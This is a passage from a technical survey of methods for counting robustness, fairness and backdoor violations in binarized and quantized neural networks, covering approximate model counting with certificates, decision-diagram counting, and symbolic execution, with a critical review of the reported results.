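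Testing random inputs is a much simpler way to estimate a proportion, and it works well when violations are common. By Chebyshev's inequality, about 25/*p* random inputs are enough to estimate a proportion *p* to within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. That is about 230 inputs if *p* is 11%, but 25 billion if *p* is one in a billion. Sampling also cannot prove that there are no violations.

Exact counting avoids both problems but is computationally hard. Baluta and colleagues proved that one can turn any formula made of clauses into a binarized network and a property with the same number of solutions. Counting violations exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any such formula, which researchers believe to be much harder than deciding whether a solution exists. Baluta and colleagues therefore approximated the count, with a guaranteed bound on the error.

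### Halving the solutions at random

The counter they used, ApproxMC, estimates a large number of solutions by cutting it down at random until a SAT solver can list what is left. Its cutting tool is the XOR constraint, which takes some of the variables and requires the number of true ones among them to be odd, or else requires it to be even. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe the algorithm. With the usual settings, it works as follows:

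1. The solver lists solutions one at a time. If it finds fewer than 73, the count is exact and the algorithm stops.
2. Otherwise the algorithm draws a sequence of random XOR constraints. Each includes every input variable with probability 1/2, and a coin flip decides between odd and even.
3. It finds the smallest number *m* such that fewer than 73 solutions satisfy the first *m* constraints, and lists these solutions.
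4. If *c* solutions are left, the estimate for this round is *c* × 2^m.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new constraints, for nine rounds in all, and returns the median estimate.

The four-input neuron with weights (+1, −1, +1, +1), which needs at least three agreements, shows the effect of one random constraint. It outputs +1 for five of its 16 inputs: (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the four inputs that differ from it in one position. Suppose the constraint covers *x*₁ and *x*₃. If it requires an odd number of true values, *x*₁ and *x*₃ must differ, which leaves two of the five inputs and gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. If it requires an even number, the other three inputs are left and the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. ApproxMC would list all five inputs when the count is this small, but the arithmetic is the same for larger counts.

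Each solution satisfies a random XOR constraint with probability 1/2, and for any two solutions these events are independent. If the formula has *N* solutions, an average of *N*/2^m remain after *m* constraints, and the variance is no greater than this mean. When the mean is 50, the standard deviation is at most about 7, so the estimate from a single round is usually off by a modest percentage.

Tan and his co-authors give an example formula with ten variables and 180 solutions. One constraint leaves about 90 solutions, which is still above the threshold, and a second leaves about 45. If exactly 46 are left, the round's estimate is 46 × 4 = 184, which is also the final estimate in their example.

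For a true count *N* and an estimate *E*, the algorithm guarantees

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le E \le (1+\varepsilon)\,N\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The user chooses the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. Nearly all the experiments with binarized networks used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which means that the estimate must be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. For 180 solutions, that range is 100 to 324.

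The value of δ determines the number of rounds, here nine. The proof shows that a single round has at most a 0.36 probability of falling outside the range. The median can fall outside only if at least five of the nine rounds do, which has a probability of at most about 0.19. With seven rounds, this bound would be about 0.22, which is too high. The value of ε determines the threshold, here 73, and a smaller ε requires the solver to list more solutions in every round.

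These settings are loose for comparing networks. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee alone shows which true count is larger only if the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.24.

### An encoding that preserves the count

An encoding that works for a yes-or-no check can still give the wrong count. Translating a cardinality constraint into clauses adds auxiliary variables, and if the clauses leave one of these variables free, a single input corresponds to several solutions of the formula and is counted more than once.

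Baluta and her co-authors' encoding describes a small sorting circuit. To require that both *x*₁ and *x*₃ are true, the circuit sorts the two values and the formula requires the smaller one to be true. The formula doesn't fix the variable for the larger one, so the only valid input appears twice, once with this variable true and once with it false. This wouldn't affect a SAT solver, but a naive counter would return 2 instead of 1.

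To fix this, they count only distinct assignments to the input variables, which is known as projected counting. They proved that the projected count equals the number of inputs that satisfy the original constraint. They also proved that this holds for combined encodings of several neurons, several networks and a property, so their tool, NPAQ, can count solutions to questions that involve two networks.

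### Robustness counts

For the robustness tests, Baluta and her co-authors shrank MNIST images to 10 by 10 pixels and made every pixel black or white. They trained four networks with 70 to 400 hidden neurons and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. For 30 test images per network, NPAQ counted the misclassified inputs at different distances from the image, with a limit of 24 hours per count. The table gives the average share of inputs that each network misclassified.

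| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flipped pixels | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

The network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons had fewer adversarial inputs than the network with one hidden layer at distances of up to four flips, although the latter had the fewest at every distance according to the paper's text. The text also says that the most accurate network had the most adversarial inputs, which is true only at five flips. At that distance, 17 of this network's 30 counts ran out of time, so its average of 38.7% covers only the other 13 images, which may not be typical.

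They next tested whether adversarial training helps. They applied two versions of it to each network, took two snapshots of each version, and counted misclassified inputs within two flips. The original network had fewer misclassified inputs in 11 of 16 comparisons, which agrees with an earlier claim that binarized networks may be more robust without such training.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The largest difference in any comparison was a factor of 1.86, but the guarantee only establishes a real difference when the factor exceeds 3.24. Averaging over 30 images should cancel some of the error, but the guarantee does not determine how much. Approximation was also unnecessary, because only 5,051 inputs lie within two flips of a 100-pixel image and a program could have run the network on all of them.

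### Backdoors and fairness

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains a network to output a chosen class whenever a certain pattern appears in an image. Researchers normally measure how often this works on test images that carry the pattern. Baluta and her co-authors instead fixed the pattern, left the remaining 96 pixels free, and counted how many of the 2^96 possible images received the attacker's class. They did this for 20 networks at three stages of training.

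The two measures often disagreed. One network gave the attacker's class to 77.7% of the test images with the pattern, but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. For another network, the figures were 12.0% and 25.4%. The measures also disagreed in 10 of 20 cases about which of the three stages of a network had the most effective backdoor.

This shows that a backdoor's success on test images does not extend to all images, but that may not matter to an attacker. Almost all of the 2^96 images are random dots that look nothing like a digit. An attacker who wants to fool a digit reader needs the backdoor to work on digits, and the test images are a better measure of that.

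The fairness tests used the Adult data set, whose 48,842 census records are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ encoded two copies of a network, gave them inputs that were identical except for one attribute, and counted how often the predictions agreed. Averaged over four networks and three attributes (gender, race and marital status), changing the attribute changed the prediction for about 19% of inputs.

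In the smallest single-layer network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the largest network, the same change lowered the prediction more often (10.2% of inputs) than it raised it (5.8%). Both networks were trained on the same data, so a developer could use such counts to choose between them. As with the backdoors, the percentages count every combination of attributes equally, including many that describe no real person.

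The fairness results also indicate how accurate the estimates were. NPAQ separately estimated the shares of inputs for which the prediction stayed the same, rose and fell. These three shares should add up to 100%, and in the 12 cases reported they add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. Errors can cancel in a sum, but these totals suggest errors of a few percent, far less than the guarantee permits. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for three of the counts also changed them very little, and it made the tool about 16 times slower.

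NPAQ finished 1,025 of its 1,056 counts within the 24-hour limit. Most of the timeouts came from the largest network, and partly because of that network, formulas reached about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Random sampling could have estimated nearly all the paper's average proportions in seconds, because they are above 0.1%. NPAQ is worth its computing time when violations are very rare or absent. Binary decision diagrams give exact counts, and Zhang and colleagues found them 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ in their BDD4BNN experiments.

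### Checking a randomized count

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but this method can't confirm a count of 16 million violations. The tools that produce such counts are complicated enough to contain mistakes. SAT solvers now commonly produce a checkable proof when a formula has no solution.

A randomized algorithm needs more than this, because even a flawless run can give a bad estimate. Tan and colleagues proved the algorithm's guarantee once, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For each run, the counter then writes a certificate showing that it followed the algorithm, and a checker derived from the Isabelle proof checks the certificate.

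For each of the nine rounds, the certificate records only the number of constraints *m* and two lists of solutions. The first list contains at least 73 different solutions that satisfy the first *m* − 1 constraints, which proves that stopping earlier would have been wrong. The second contains the solutions that satisfy all *m* constraints. The checker confirms that every listed solution is genuine. To confirm that the second list is complete, it excludes those solutions from the formula and has a solver prove that no others exist. Nine such proofs are enough however many variables the formula has, whereas the counter's own search makes many more solver calls.

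The random bits come from a source outside the counter, and the checker receives the same bits. Otherwise, a faulty counter could use constraints that were not random, and the guarantee would not hold.

On general counting problems, the checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 certificates and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average. The project also exposed several previously unreported mistakes. CryptoMiniSat, the solver that ApproxMC uses, had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints. ApproxMC drew its random bits with a slight bias and could enter an infinite loop for some random seeds. The published proof of the guarantee omitted the condition that one of its bounds requires ε to be at most 1.

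### Certificates for binarized networks

The size of the formulas limited this method when it was applied to binarized networks. A certificate lists solutions in full, including the values of all auxiliary variables. With millions of these variables, each solution takes up megabytes, and the checker has to read hundreds of solutions.

Yang and colleagues removed the auxiliary variables by giving every tool in the chain a direct representation of a neuron. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, works directly on cardinality constraints, as MiniSatCS does. Unlike MiniSatCS, it can also handle XOR constraints, which ApproxMC needs, and write proofs. It also records shorter reasons for its deductions. If a neuron needs three true literals and five are true, MiniSatCS records all five as the reason for the output, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN records only three. With proof writing turned off, CryptoMiniSat-BNN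 was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS on the 960 robustness questions.

The proof format needed a new kind of step as well. Standard formats contain only clauses, so a proof about neurons would first have to break each neuron into thousands of them. In the new format, a step can state that a clause follows directly from a neuron. The paper illustrates this with a small formula that has no solution. It requires that

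- *x*₁ is true or *x*₂ is false;
- *x*₁ is false or *x*₃ is true;
- an odd number of the literals *x*₁, ¬*x*₂ and ¬*x*₃ are true;
- *x*₄ is false;
- *x*₄ is true exactly when at least two of *x*₁, ¬*x*₂ and *x*₃ are true.

The last condition is a neuron with output *x*₄. Since the output is false, at most one of its three literals can be true. From this the proof derives that *x*₁ and *x*₃ are not both true, and that if *x*₃ is true then *x*₂ is true. Suppose *x*₃ is true. Then *x*₁ is false and *x*₂ is true, which violates the first condition, so *x*₃ must be false. The second condition then makes *x*₁ false, and the first makes *x*₂ false. This makes two of the literals in the third condition true, which completes the proof because that condition requires an odd number.

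To check a step that derives a clause from a neuron, the checker assumes that the clause is false and counts the neuron's true and false literals. It accepts the clause if the counts contradict the neuron's output. The developers formally verified this checker down to its machine code, so its users do not have to trust the solver or a compiler. The solver cannot use a few simplifications that the proof format does not support, such as replacing one variable in a neuron with an equivalent one.

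The work on certificates exposed another bug, in the new solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint in terms of the opposite literals. For instance, if fewer than three of four literals are true, at least two of their negations are true. The code rewrote the constraint but did not update which values of the literals it was watching for, so it miscounted and drew false conclusions. The developers found the error when they ran benchmark problems through the checker, and they write that it would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

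### How many results could be certified

Yang and his co-authors tested their tools on the 960 robustness questions from 2019, which cover the original networks and the adversarially trained ones. For the 125 questions without a violation, they asked each solver to prove that none exists, with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool. They compared their approach with translating the questions into clauses or into linear constraints over true-or-false variables. For counting, they used all 960 questions, a limit of 5,000 seconds, and the usual ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

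| Task | Representation of neurons | Questions | Answered | Answered and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no violation exists | Clauses | 125 | 77 | 77 |
| Prove that no violation exists | Linear constraints | 125 | 123 | 67 |
| Prove that no violation exists | Direct | 125 | 125 | 124 |
| Count violations | Clauses | 960 | 663 | 41 |
| Count violations | Direct | 960 | 832 | 827 |

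The direct representation made a larger difference to checking than to solving. The linear-constraint solver RoundingSat answered almost as many questions as the new solver, but its checker finished only about half of the proofs within the time limit. The clause-based counter answered 663 questions, but its checker confirmed only 41 of the answers, mostly because the certificates were so large. With direct constraints, the checker confirmed all but five answers.

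The paper reports average speedups over the clause-based route of 9 times for proofs and 218 times for counts. Each figure covers only questions that both routes certified. For counting there were at most 41 of these, so the second figure is a rough guide at best. Writing certificates reduced the number of questions the new counter answered from 868 to 832.

The networks are still the ones that Baluta and her co-authors trained in 2019, with at most 400 hidden neurons and 100 binary inputs. Of the 960 counts, 133 still lack a certificate. Jia and Rinard had verified much larger binarized networks five years earlier, but without certificates, and they had trained those networks to be easy to verify.

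### What a certificate leaves out

If the checker accepts a certificate that no violation exists, the formula has no solution, even if the solver has bugs. The certificate does not show that the formula describes the trained network. A separate program turns weights and batch normalization constants into thresholds, and if it made a mistake, the certificate would be valid but for a different network. For example, the four-input neuron needs at least 2.3 agreements, which the program must round up to 3. If it rounded down to 2, every later step could still pass the checker.

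The formula also leaves out how the images are prepared. The benchmark networks receive 100 black or white pixels, so the certified results cover flips of those pixels, but do not directly cover changes to the original 28-by-28 grey-scale picture.

The guarantee for a count also depends on the random bits. Somebody who could choose the bits, or repeat the count and keep the most convenient result, could obtain a valid certificate for a misleading estimate. Even with properly random bits, a certified count has up to a 20% chance of falling outside the stated range. Under the guarantee, about 165 of 827 certified counts could therefore be off by more than a factor of 1.8 on average, although the fairness totals suggest that the real number is much lower. Users who need more certainty can reduce δ, which adds rounds to both the count and the check. A certified proof that no violation exists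 has no such chance of error.

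## Exact counting with binary decision diagrams (2019 to 2024)

A binary decision diagram gives an exact count of violations without random choices. Building the diagram takes nearly all the computation, and this step fails if it runs out of time or memory. Once built, the diagram can be used to answer many questions about the same region, usually within seconds.

### Reduced diagrams and the order of variables

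In an ordered diagram, every path from the top node to a leaf tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some of them. Software keeps the diagram small by deleting any node whose two edges lead to the same node, because its test makes no difference, and by merging nodes that represent the same function.

Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that for a given order, every function has exactly one diagram reduced in this way. A program can therefore tell whether two functions are equal by checking whether their diagrams have the same top node.

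The order in which a diagram tests its variables can determine whether it is practical. For example, suppose a function is true if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both true, or *x*₃ and *x*₄, or *x*₅ and *x*₆. A diagram that tests the variables in numerical order needs six nodes besides the leaves. If it tests *x*₁, *x*₃ and *x*₅ first, it needs 14, because it must keep nearly every combination of their values separate until it tests the variables paired with them. With ten pairs instead of three, the diagrams need 20 and 2,046 nodes.

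Counting takes one pass from the leaves to the top. The leaf marked 1 has a count of one, and the leaf marked 0 has zero. Every other node's count is the sum of the counts at the ends of its two edges. For each variable that an edge skips, the program doubles that edge's count, because the skipped variable can take either value.

### Learning a diagram from queries

In 2019, Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi built diagrams for binarized networks with a learning algorithm that uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on a single input. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the whole input region, using a SAT solver to search for an input on which the two differ. The algorithm uses any such input to correct and enlarge the diagram. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the diagram is exact.

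The number of queries limits this method. According to Zhang and colleagues, learning a final diagram with *N* nodes and *m* variables takes *N* equivalence queries and 6*N*² + *N* log *m* membership queries. A diagram of 10,000 nodes would require 10,000 SAT calls and about 600 million runs of the network. The learning method scaled to networks with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and two classes. For one of these, it took 403 seconds to cover all inputs within six flips of a given image.

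BDD4BNN builds the diagram directly from the network's weights, so it needs no queries. It took about 3 seconds for regions of the same radius on a network with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten classes.

### A grid for each neuron

BDD4BNN turns each neuron's cardinality constraint into a grid. If the constraint requires at least *k* of *n* literals to be true, a program reading the literals one by one only needs to track how many were true and how many were false. It can stop once *k* are true, because the constraint then holds, or once *n* − *k* + 1 are false, because *k* true literals are no longer possible.

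These two numbers give a position in a grid with *k* rows and *n* − *k* + 1 columns. A true literal leads one row down, and a false literal leads one column to the right. A step past the bottom row ends at leaf 1, and a step past the last column ends at leaf 0.

The four-input neuron used earlier outputs +1 if at least three of *x*₁, ¬*x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are true, so its grid has three rows and two columns. The top left node tests *x*₁. The nodes below it and to its right both test ¬*x*₂, one for when *x*₁ is true and the other for when it is false. Two nodes test *x*₃ and one tests *x*₄. The last column of the table gives the number of ways to complete the input from each node so that the constraint holds.

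| Position in grid | Literal | If true, go to | If false, go to | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | *x*₁ | Row 2, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Row 1, column 2 | ¬*x*₂ | Row 2, column 2 | Leaf 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Row 2, column 1 | ¬*x*₂ | Row 3, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Row 2, column 2 | *x*₃ | Row 3, column 2 | Leaf 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Row 3, column 1 | *x*₃ | Leaf 1 | Row 3, column 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
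| Row 3, column 2 | *x*₄ | Leaf 1 | Leaf 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The count starts in the last row of the table and ends in the first, which gives 5 solutions out of 16 inputs. In row 3, column 1, a true *x*₃ is the third true literal needed, so *x*₄ can take either value and this edge contributes two solutions. BDD4BNN also builds the grid from the bottom right corner, so that both successors of a node exist before it creates the node. For a negated literal such as ¬*x*₂, the diagram tests *x*₂ and swaps the two edges.

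The grid has *k*(*n* − *k* + 1) nodes. A neuron with 100 inputs and *k* = 50 needs 2,550 nodes, compared with about 10^29 clauses in the simplest translation for a SAT solver. For a single neuron, the order of the variables does not affect the size, because only the number of true literals matters. The order does affect the size when the diagram represents several neurons with different weights.

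### From the input region to the classes

A Hamming ball is also a cardinality constraint, because if at most *r* of *n* pixels may differ from a given image, at least *n* − *r* must agree with it. For an image of 784 pixels and up to four flips, the grid has 780 rows and five columns, and its 3,900 nodes represent about 15.7 billion images. BDD4BNN also accepts regions in which the user chooses which pixels can vary and fixes the rest. The diagram for such a region needs only one node per fixed pixel.

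The tool then works through the network block by block:

1. For each neuron in the first block, it builds the grid and restricts it to the input region. It adds a new variable for the neuron's output, which must be true exactly when the constraint holds.
2. It combines the diagrams of all the neurons in the block. The result pairs every input in the region with the outputs that the block computes for it.
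3. It removes the input variables from a copy of this diagram, which leaves the set of outputs that the block can produce. The next block has to handle only these.
4. It builds the next block in the same way, joins it to the previous diagram through the variables they share, and removes those variables. The new diagram links the original inputs directly to the outputs of the latest block.
5. After the last internal block, it builds one diagram for each class. With ten classes, each class needs nine cardinality constraints, one for every rival it must beat. The constraints also reproduce the rule that the first class wins a tie.

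Each input in the region belongs to exactly one class's final diagram. Someone who cares about only one kind of error can build just the diagram for the corresponding class.

A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the steps. Its first neuron is the one above, and its second outputs +1 if at least three of *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are true. The network chooses class A if both neurons output +1 and class B otherwise. The region contains (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the four inputs one flip away from it.

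The first neuron outputs +1 for exactly the five inputs in the region, so it is constant there. The second neuron outputs +1 for the original input and for the one with *x*₂ flipped, and −1 for the other three. The block can therefore produce only two of the four possible output pairs, and the output layer only has to handle these two. The diagram for class A contains two inputs and the diagram for class B contains three, so the region has three violations if A is the correct class.

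In step 2, Zhang and colleagues combined the neurons by repeatedly splitting the block in half, which was about twice as fast as adding one neuron at a time. The tool can reuse its diagrams when the radius changes. To shrink a ball, it intersects the finished class diagrams with the smaller region. To enlarge it by one flip, it builds diagrams only for the inputs at the new distance and merges them with the old ones.

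### How far the construction scales

The tests used 12 networks trained on shrunken or full-size MNIST images with black and white pixels. Each network had ten test images, one per digit. Each run used one processor core on a machine with 128 GB of memory and had an eight-hour limit.

Building diagrams for the whole input space was practical only for very small networks. Encoding a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took about three hours and 153 million nodes, and that network classified only 27% of the test images correctly. The tool timed out on a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons.

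Hamming balls were much easier. The table shows the average time in seconds to build the diagrams for six of the networks.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Up to 2 flips | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.65 | 22.7 | 653 | 17,399 (1 failed) | all failed |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 2.0 | 63.3 | 1,429 | 17,039 (4 failed) | all failed |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 0.30 | 4.9 | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5 failed) |
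| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 238 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 403 | 11,058 (1 failed) |

On the eight larger networks, the tool finished every run with up to four flips, 75 of 80 with five and 48 of 80 with six. The largest network had four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. The most accurate network had 180 hidden neurons and classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, which is poor for MNIST.

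For the smaller images, running the network on every input in the ball would be faster than using BDD4BNN. With 100 pixels and up to four flips, a program that evaluates a million inputs per second, a realistic rate for bitwise operations on such small networks, would need about 4 seconds. BDD4BNN needed 653 seconds for the network with one layer of 100 neurons. With up to six flips, the program would need about 21 minutes, while BDD4BNN failed on all ten images.

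The comparison reverses on full-size images. The program would need more than four hours for up to four flips and about ten years for six. BDD4BNN took 7 to 17 seconds for four flips and between four minutes and three hours for six.

### Where the diagrams blow up

A diagram for a single neuron tracks one count, but a diagram for a whole layer must track the counts of all its neurons at once because their weights differ. Two partly read inputs can share a node only if they lead to the same outputs for every setting of the remaining pixels, which becomes rarer as the number of neurons in the layer grows.

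The diagrams for the network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons shared few nodes between inputs. They needed 5,295 nodes on average for the 5,051 inputs within two flips. For the 4.1 million inputs within four flips, they needed 1.6 million nodes, so the tool was storing the region almost input by input. The 784-pixel network with 180 hidden neurons needed only 86,413 nodes for 15.7 billion inputs.

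A likely reason for this difference is that flipping a few of the 784 pixels rarely moves a neuron's count across its threshold. Most neurons in the first layer are then constant throughout the region and can be removed from the problem. The narrower first layers, with 30 or 50 neurons, also help.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons per layer affects computation time much more than the number of layers. Increasing a single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons raised the average time for four flips from 109 to 653 seconds. Adding a second layer of 20 neurons to the layer of 50 reduced the average from 109 to 45 seconds.

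The tool reached a similar limit on regions with freely chosen pixels. It completed every run with up to 25 free pixels, but with 30 it failed in 33 of 80 runs. All the failures were on networks with 100 inputs.

### Comparison with approximate counts

In approximate counting, the formula takes little computation to build but each count takes a lot, the reverse of counting with BDDs. Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on four networks, using ten images per network and two to four flips. BDD4BNN finished all 120 counts, and NPAQ finished 115.

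The speedup of 5 to 1,340 times depended heavily on how large the diagrams became. On the network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, BDD4BNN was 416 times faster for two flips, 40 times for three and only 5 times for four. On the 784-pixel network, the speedup grew from 693 to 1,250 times. The comparison predates the faster approximate counter that Yang and his co-authors built in 2025, so it does not show which method is faster now.

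Exact counts can also be used to check the approximate ones. NPAQ's estimates are guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count 80% of the time, and they were in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%. This shortfall could easily be chance, but 26 large errors are far more than expected given how consistent NPAQ's fairness totals were. The cause could be randomness in the estimates, a mistake in one of the tools, or a difference in what the tools counted.

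At least one figure in the comparison must be wrong. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the reported share of misclassified inputs rises from 26% within three flips to 97% within four. But in a separate experiment in the same paper, the share within four flips was at most 3% for four of the ten images, so the average could not exceed 70%. The error may have inflated the number of discrepancies between the tools.

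### Class distributions and safe distances

The class diagrams show which mistakes a network makes as well as how many. The test image of a 1 had 307,721 variants within two pixel flips. The 784-pixel network with 180 hidden neurons classified 49,016 of them as a 2 and the rest correctly. Within four flips, it misclassified 2.8 billion of 15.7 billion variants, again always as a 2. The network is therefore not robust around this image, but no combination of up to four flips can make it classify the 1 as any digit other than 1 or 2.

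Exact counts are most informative when violations are rare. In one test, the 28 pixels in the top row of an image could vary, which gives about 268 million variants. For a test image of a 7, the same network misclassified only 110 of these, all as an 8. BDD4BNN counted them in less than a minute, whereas random testing would need about 2.4 million samples on average to find one.

The tool can also search for the largest number of flips at which the share of misclassified inputs stays within a chosen limit. It starts from a given number and raises it if the share is acceptable or lowers it if not. The share does not always rise with the number of flips, so the search may stop before reaching a larger acceptable number. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, for example, the average share fell from 39.0% within three flips to 36.7% within four.

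With limits of 0% and 3%, Zhang and colleagues completed 74 of 80 such searches. On the 784-pixel network, eight of the ten images had a safe distance of six flips under both limits. The identical values suggest that the search stopped at six, so the true distances may be larger. For these images, the result under the 0% limit proves that the network correctly classifies all of the roughly 3 × 10^14 variants within six flips.

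### Explanations

BDD4BNN can compute two kinds of explanation for a class. A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the class for every input in the region that has those values. If any value is dropped from the set, the guarantee fails. Essential features are the pixel values that all inputs in the class share.

In the two-neuron example, class A contains (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1, +1). Its essential features are that *x*₁, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are all +1. These three values also guarantee class A, and all three are needed, so they form a prime-implicant explanation too. A second explanation is *x*₂ = +1 alone. The region allows only one flip, so if *x*₂ has changed, the other three inputs still have their original values. This explanation depends on the region, because *x*₂ = +1 would no longer guarantee class A if two flips were allowed.

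Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both queries on a network with 784-pixel inputs, using an image of a 1. They considered variants of the image with at most four flipped pixels, and computed the pixels shared by all variants the network classified as a 2 and those shared by all variants it classified as a 5. They also computed sets of top-row pixels that always produce one of these errors. Standard software for decision diagrams includes the necessary operations, so such queries need little extra programming.

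### The journal version

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* and renamed the tool BNNQuanalyst. Their main addition was parallel computation, which they tried at three levels: dividing a single diagram operation among several processor cores with the Sylvan software package, building parts of one block at the same time, and building parts of the whole network at the same time. The first two made the construction of large diagrams significantly faster, but the third did not.

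The journal version also measures the benefit of specific design choices, including splitting blocks in half and considering only outputs that the previous block can produce. It compares the grid with another algorithm for turning cardinality constraints into diagrams, and compares BNNQuanalyst with the query-based learning method. The experiments add Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The largest networks still had four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, so the parallel version saved time but did not raise this size limit.

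### Counting violations in multi-bit networks

The grid works because every weight is +1 or −1, so a neuron's output depends only on a count. With weights such as 13 and −6, a diagram would have to track a running sum with many more possible values, and each input would have several bits. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, therefore uses a different method for multi-bit networks. They believe their tool, VerQ2, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the first to count violations in quantized networks with more than one bit.

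VerQ2 treats the network as a program and explores its possible paths, a technique called symbolic execution. Each neuron creates up to three branches, because its rounded result can fall at or below the lower limit, at or above the upper limit, or between them. The output is a constant in the first two cases and a new integer variable in the third. Each path accumulates linear conditions on the inputs, and VerQ2 abandons the path if the SMT solver Z3 finds that no input satisfies them. At the end of each remaining path, it counts the inputs that meet all the conditions and that the network misclassifies. These sets of inputs do not overlap, so the total is the sum over all paths.

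The conditions must reproduce the rounding exactly. With *d* fractional bits in the inputs and weights, the weighted sum *e* has 2*d* fractional bits, and the network rounds it back to *d*. For the stored integers, the result is *m* exactly when

$$2^d m - 2^{d-1} \le e < 2^d m + 2^{d-1}$$

The first example neuron in this report had four fractional bits and a weighted sum of 118. Adding its bias of 2, scaled by 16, gives *e* = 150. This lies between 16 × 9 − 8 = 136 and 16 × 9 + 8 = 152, so the result is 9, as before. The solver therefore needs no rounding operation, and its answers hold for the fixed-point network itself.

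In the worst case, the number of solver calls is on the order of 3^n, where n is the number of hidden and output neurons. For two hidden layers of 15 neurons and two outputs, that is about 2 × 10^15. Far fewer paths are possible in practice, because small changes to the inputs leave many neurons on a single branch. VerQ2 saves further calls by tracking the signs of values, which often settles a branch without the solver. It also keeps an input that satisfies the current path. Because that input must also satisfy one of the next branches, the solver doesn't need to check that branch. Together these steps made the tool 1.43 times faster on one medical data set and 1.13 times faster on another.

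Downing and colleagues tried several specialized programs for the final counts, but a simple loop worked best. Z3 finds one misclassified input, excludes it and searches for the next until none is left, so the running time grows with the number of misclassified inputs. If the loop runs out of time, the number found so far is a guaranteed lower bound.

### Sizes and times for 8-bit networks

The networks used 8-bit numbers with four fractional bits. The main tests covered 16 networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They had one to three hidden layers and at most 70 hidden neurons. Each network had ten test regions in which 11 of the measurements could change by up to 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The time limit was 30 minutes.

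VerQ2 gave an exact answer for 119 of the 160 regions, but 114 of these contained no violations. These proofs of robustness took 56 seconds on average. The tool found an exact count above zero for only five regions, taking 74 seconds on average. For the remaining 41, it returned a bound. In one region of about 3 billion inputs, VerQ2 found exactly 374 violations, or one in 7.9 million. In another, of 3.9 billion inputs, it could only establish a lower bound of 10,179.

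Downing and colleagues estimated that running the networks on every input would take 22 to 25 hours per region, about a thousand times longer than the exact results took. Their estimate implies a speed of only about 40,000 inputs per second. At a million per second, a region of 3 billion inputs would take 50 minutes, and VerQ2 would still be about 50 times faster.

Counts can change which of two networks is preferable. In a smaller example from the same data set, two measurements of one patient could take any value, which gave 1,089 inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 60 neurons misclassified 12 of them, and a network with two hidden layers of 15 misclassified 273. Over 11 regions, however, the second network was more robust. It kept the correct class for 95.4% of inputs on average, compared with 90.4% for the first. In their worst regions, the figures were 74.9% for the second network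 and 42.7% for the first.

Provero, which uses random sampling to put probabilistic limits on the share of misclassified inputs, was more precise than VerQ2 when violations were common. For the 41 regions that VerQ2 did not solve exactly, its upper bound on robustness was on average 5.6 percentage points looser than Provero's, although VerQ2's bound is certain and Provero's has a small chance of being wrong. For the 119 regions that VerQ2 solved exactly, Provero used the full 30 minutes and narrowed the robust share to a range of about 0.2 percentage points, which is too wide to reveal 374 violations among 3 billion inputs.

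## Why a proof over real numbers can fail on the deployed network (2020 to 2026)

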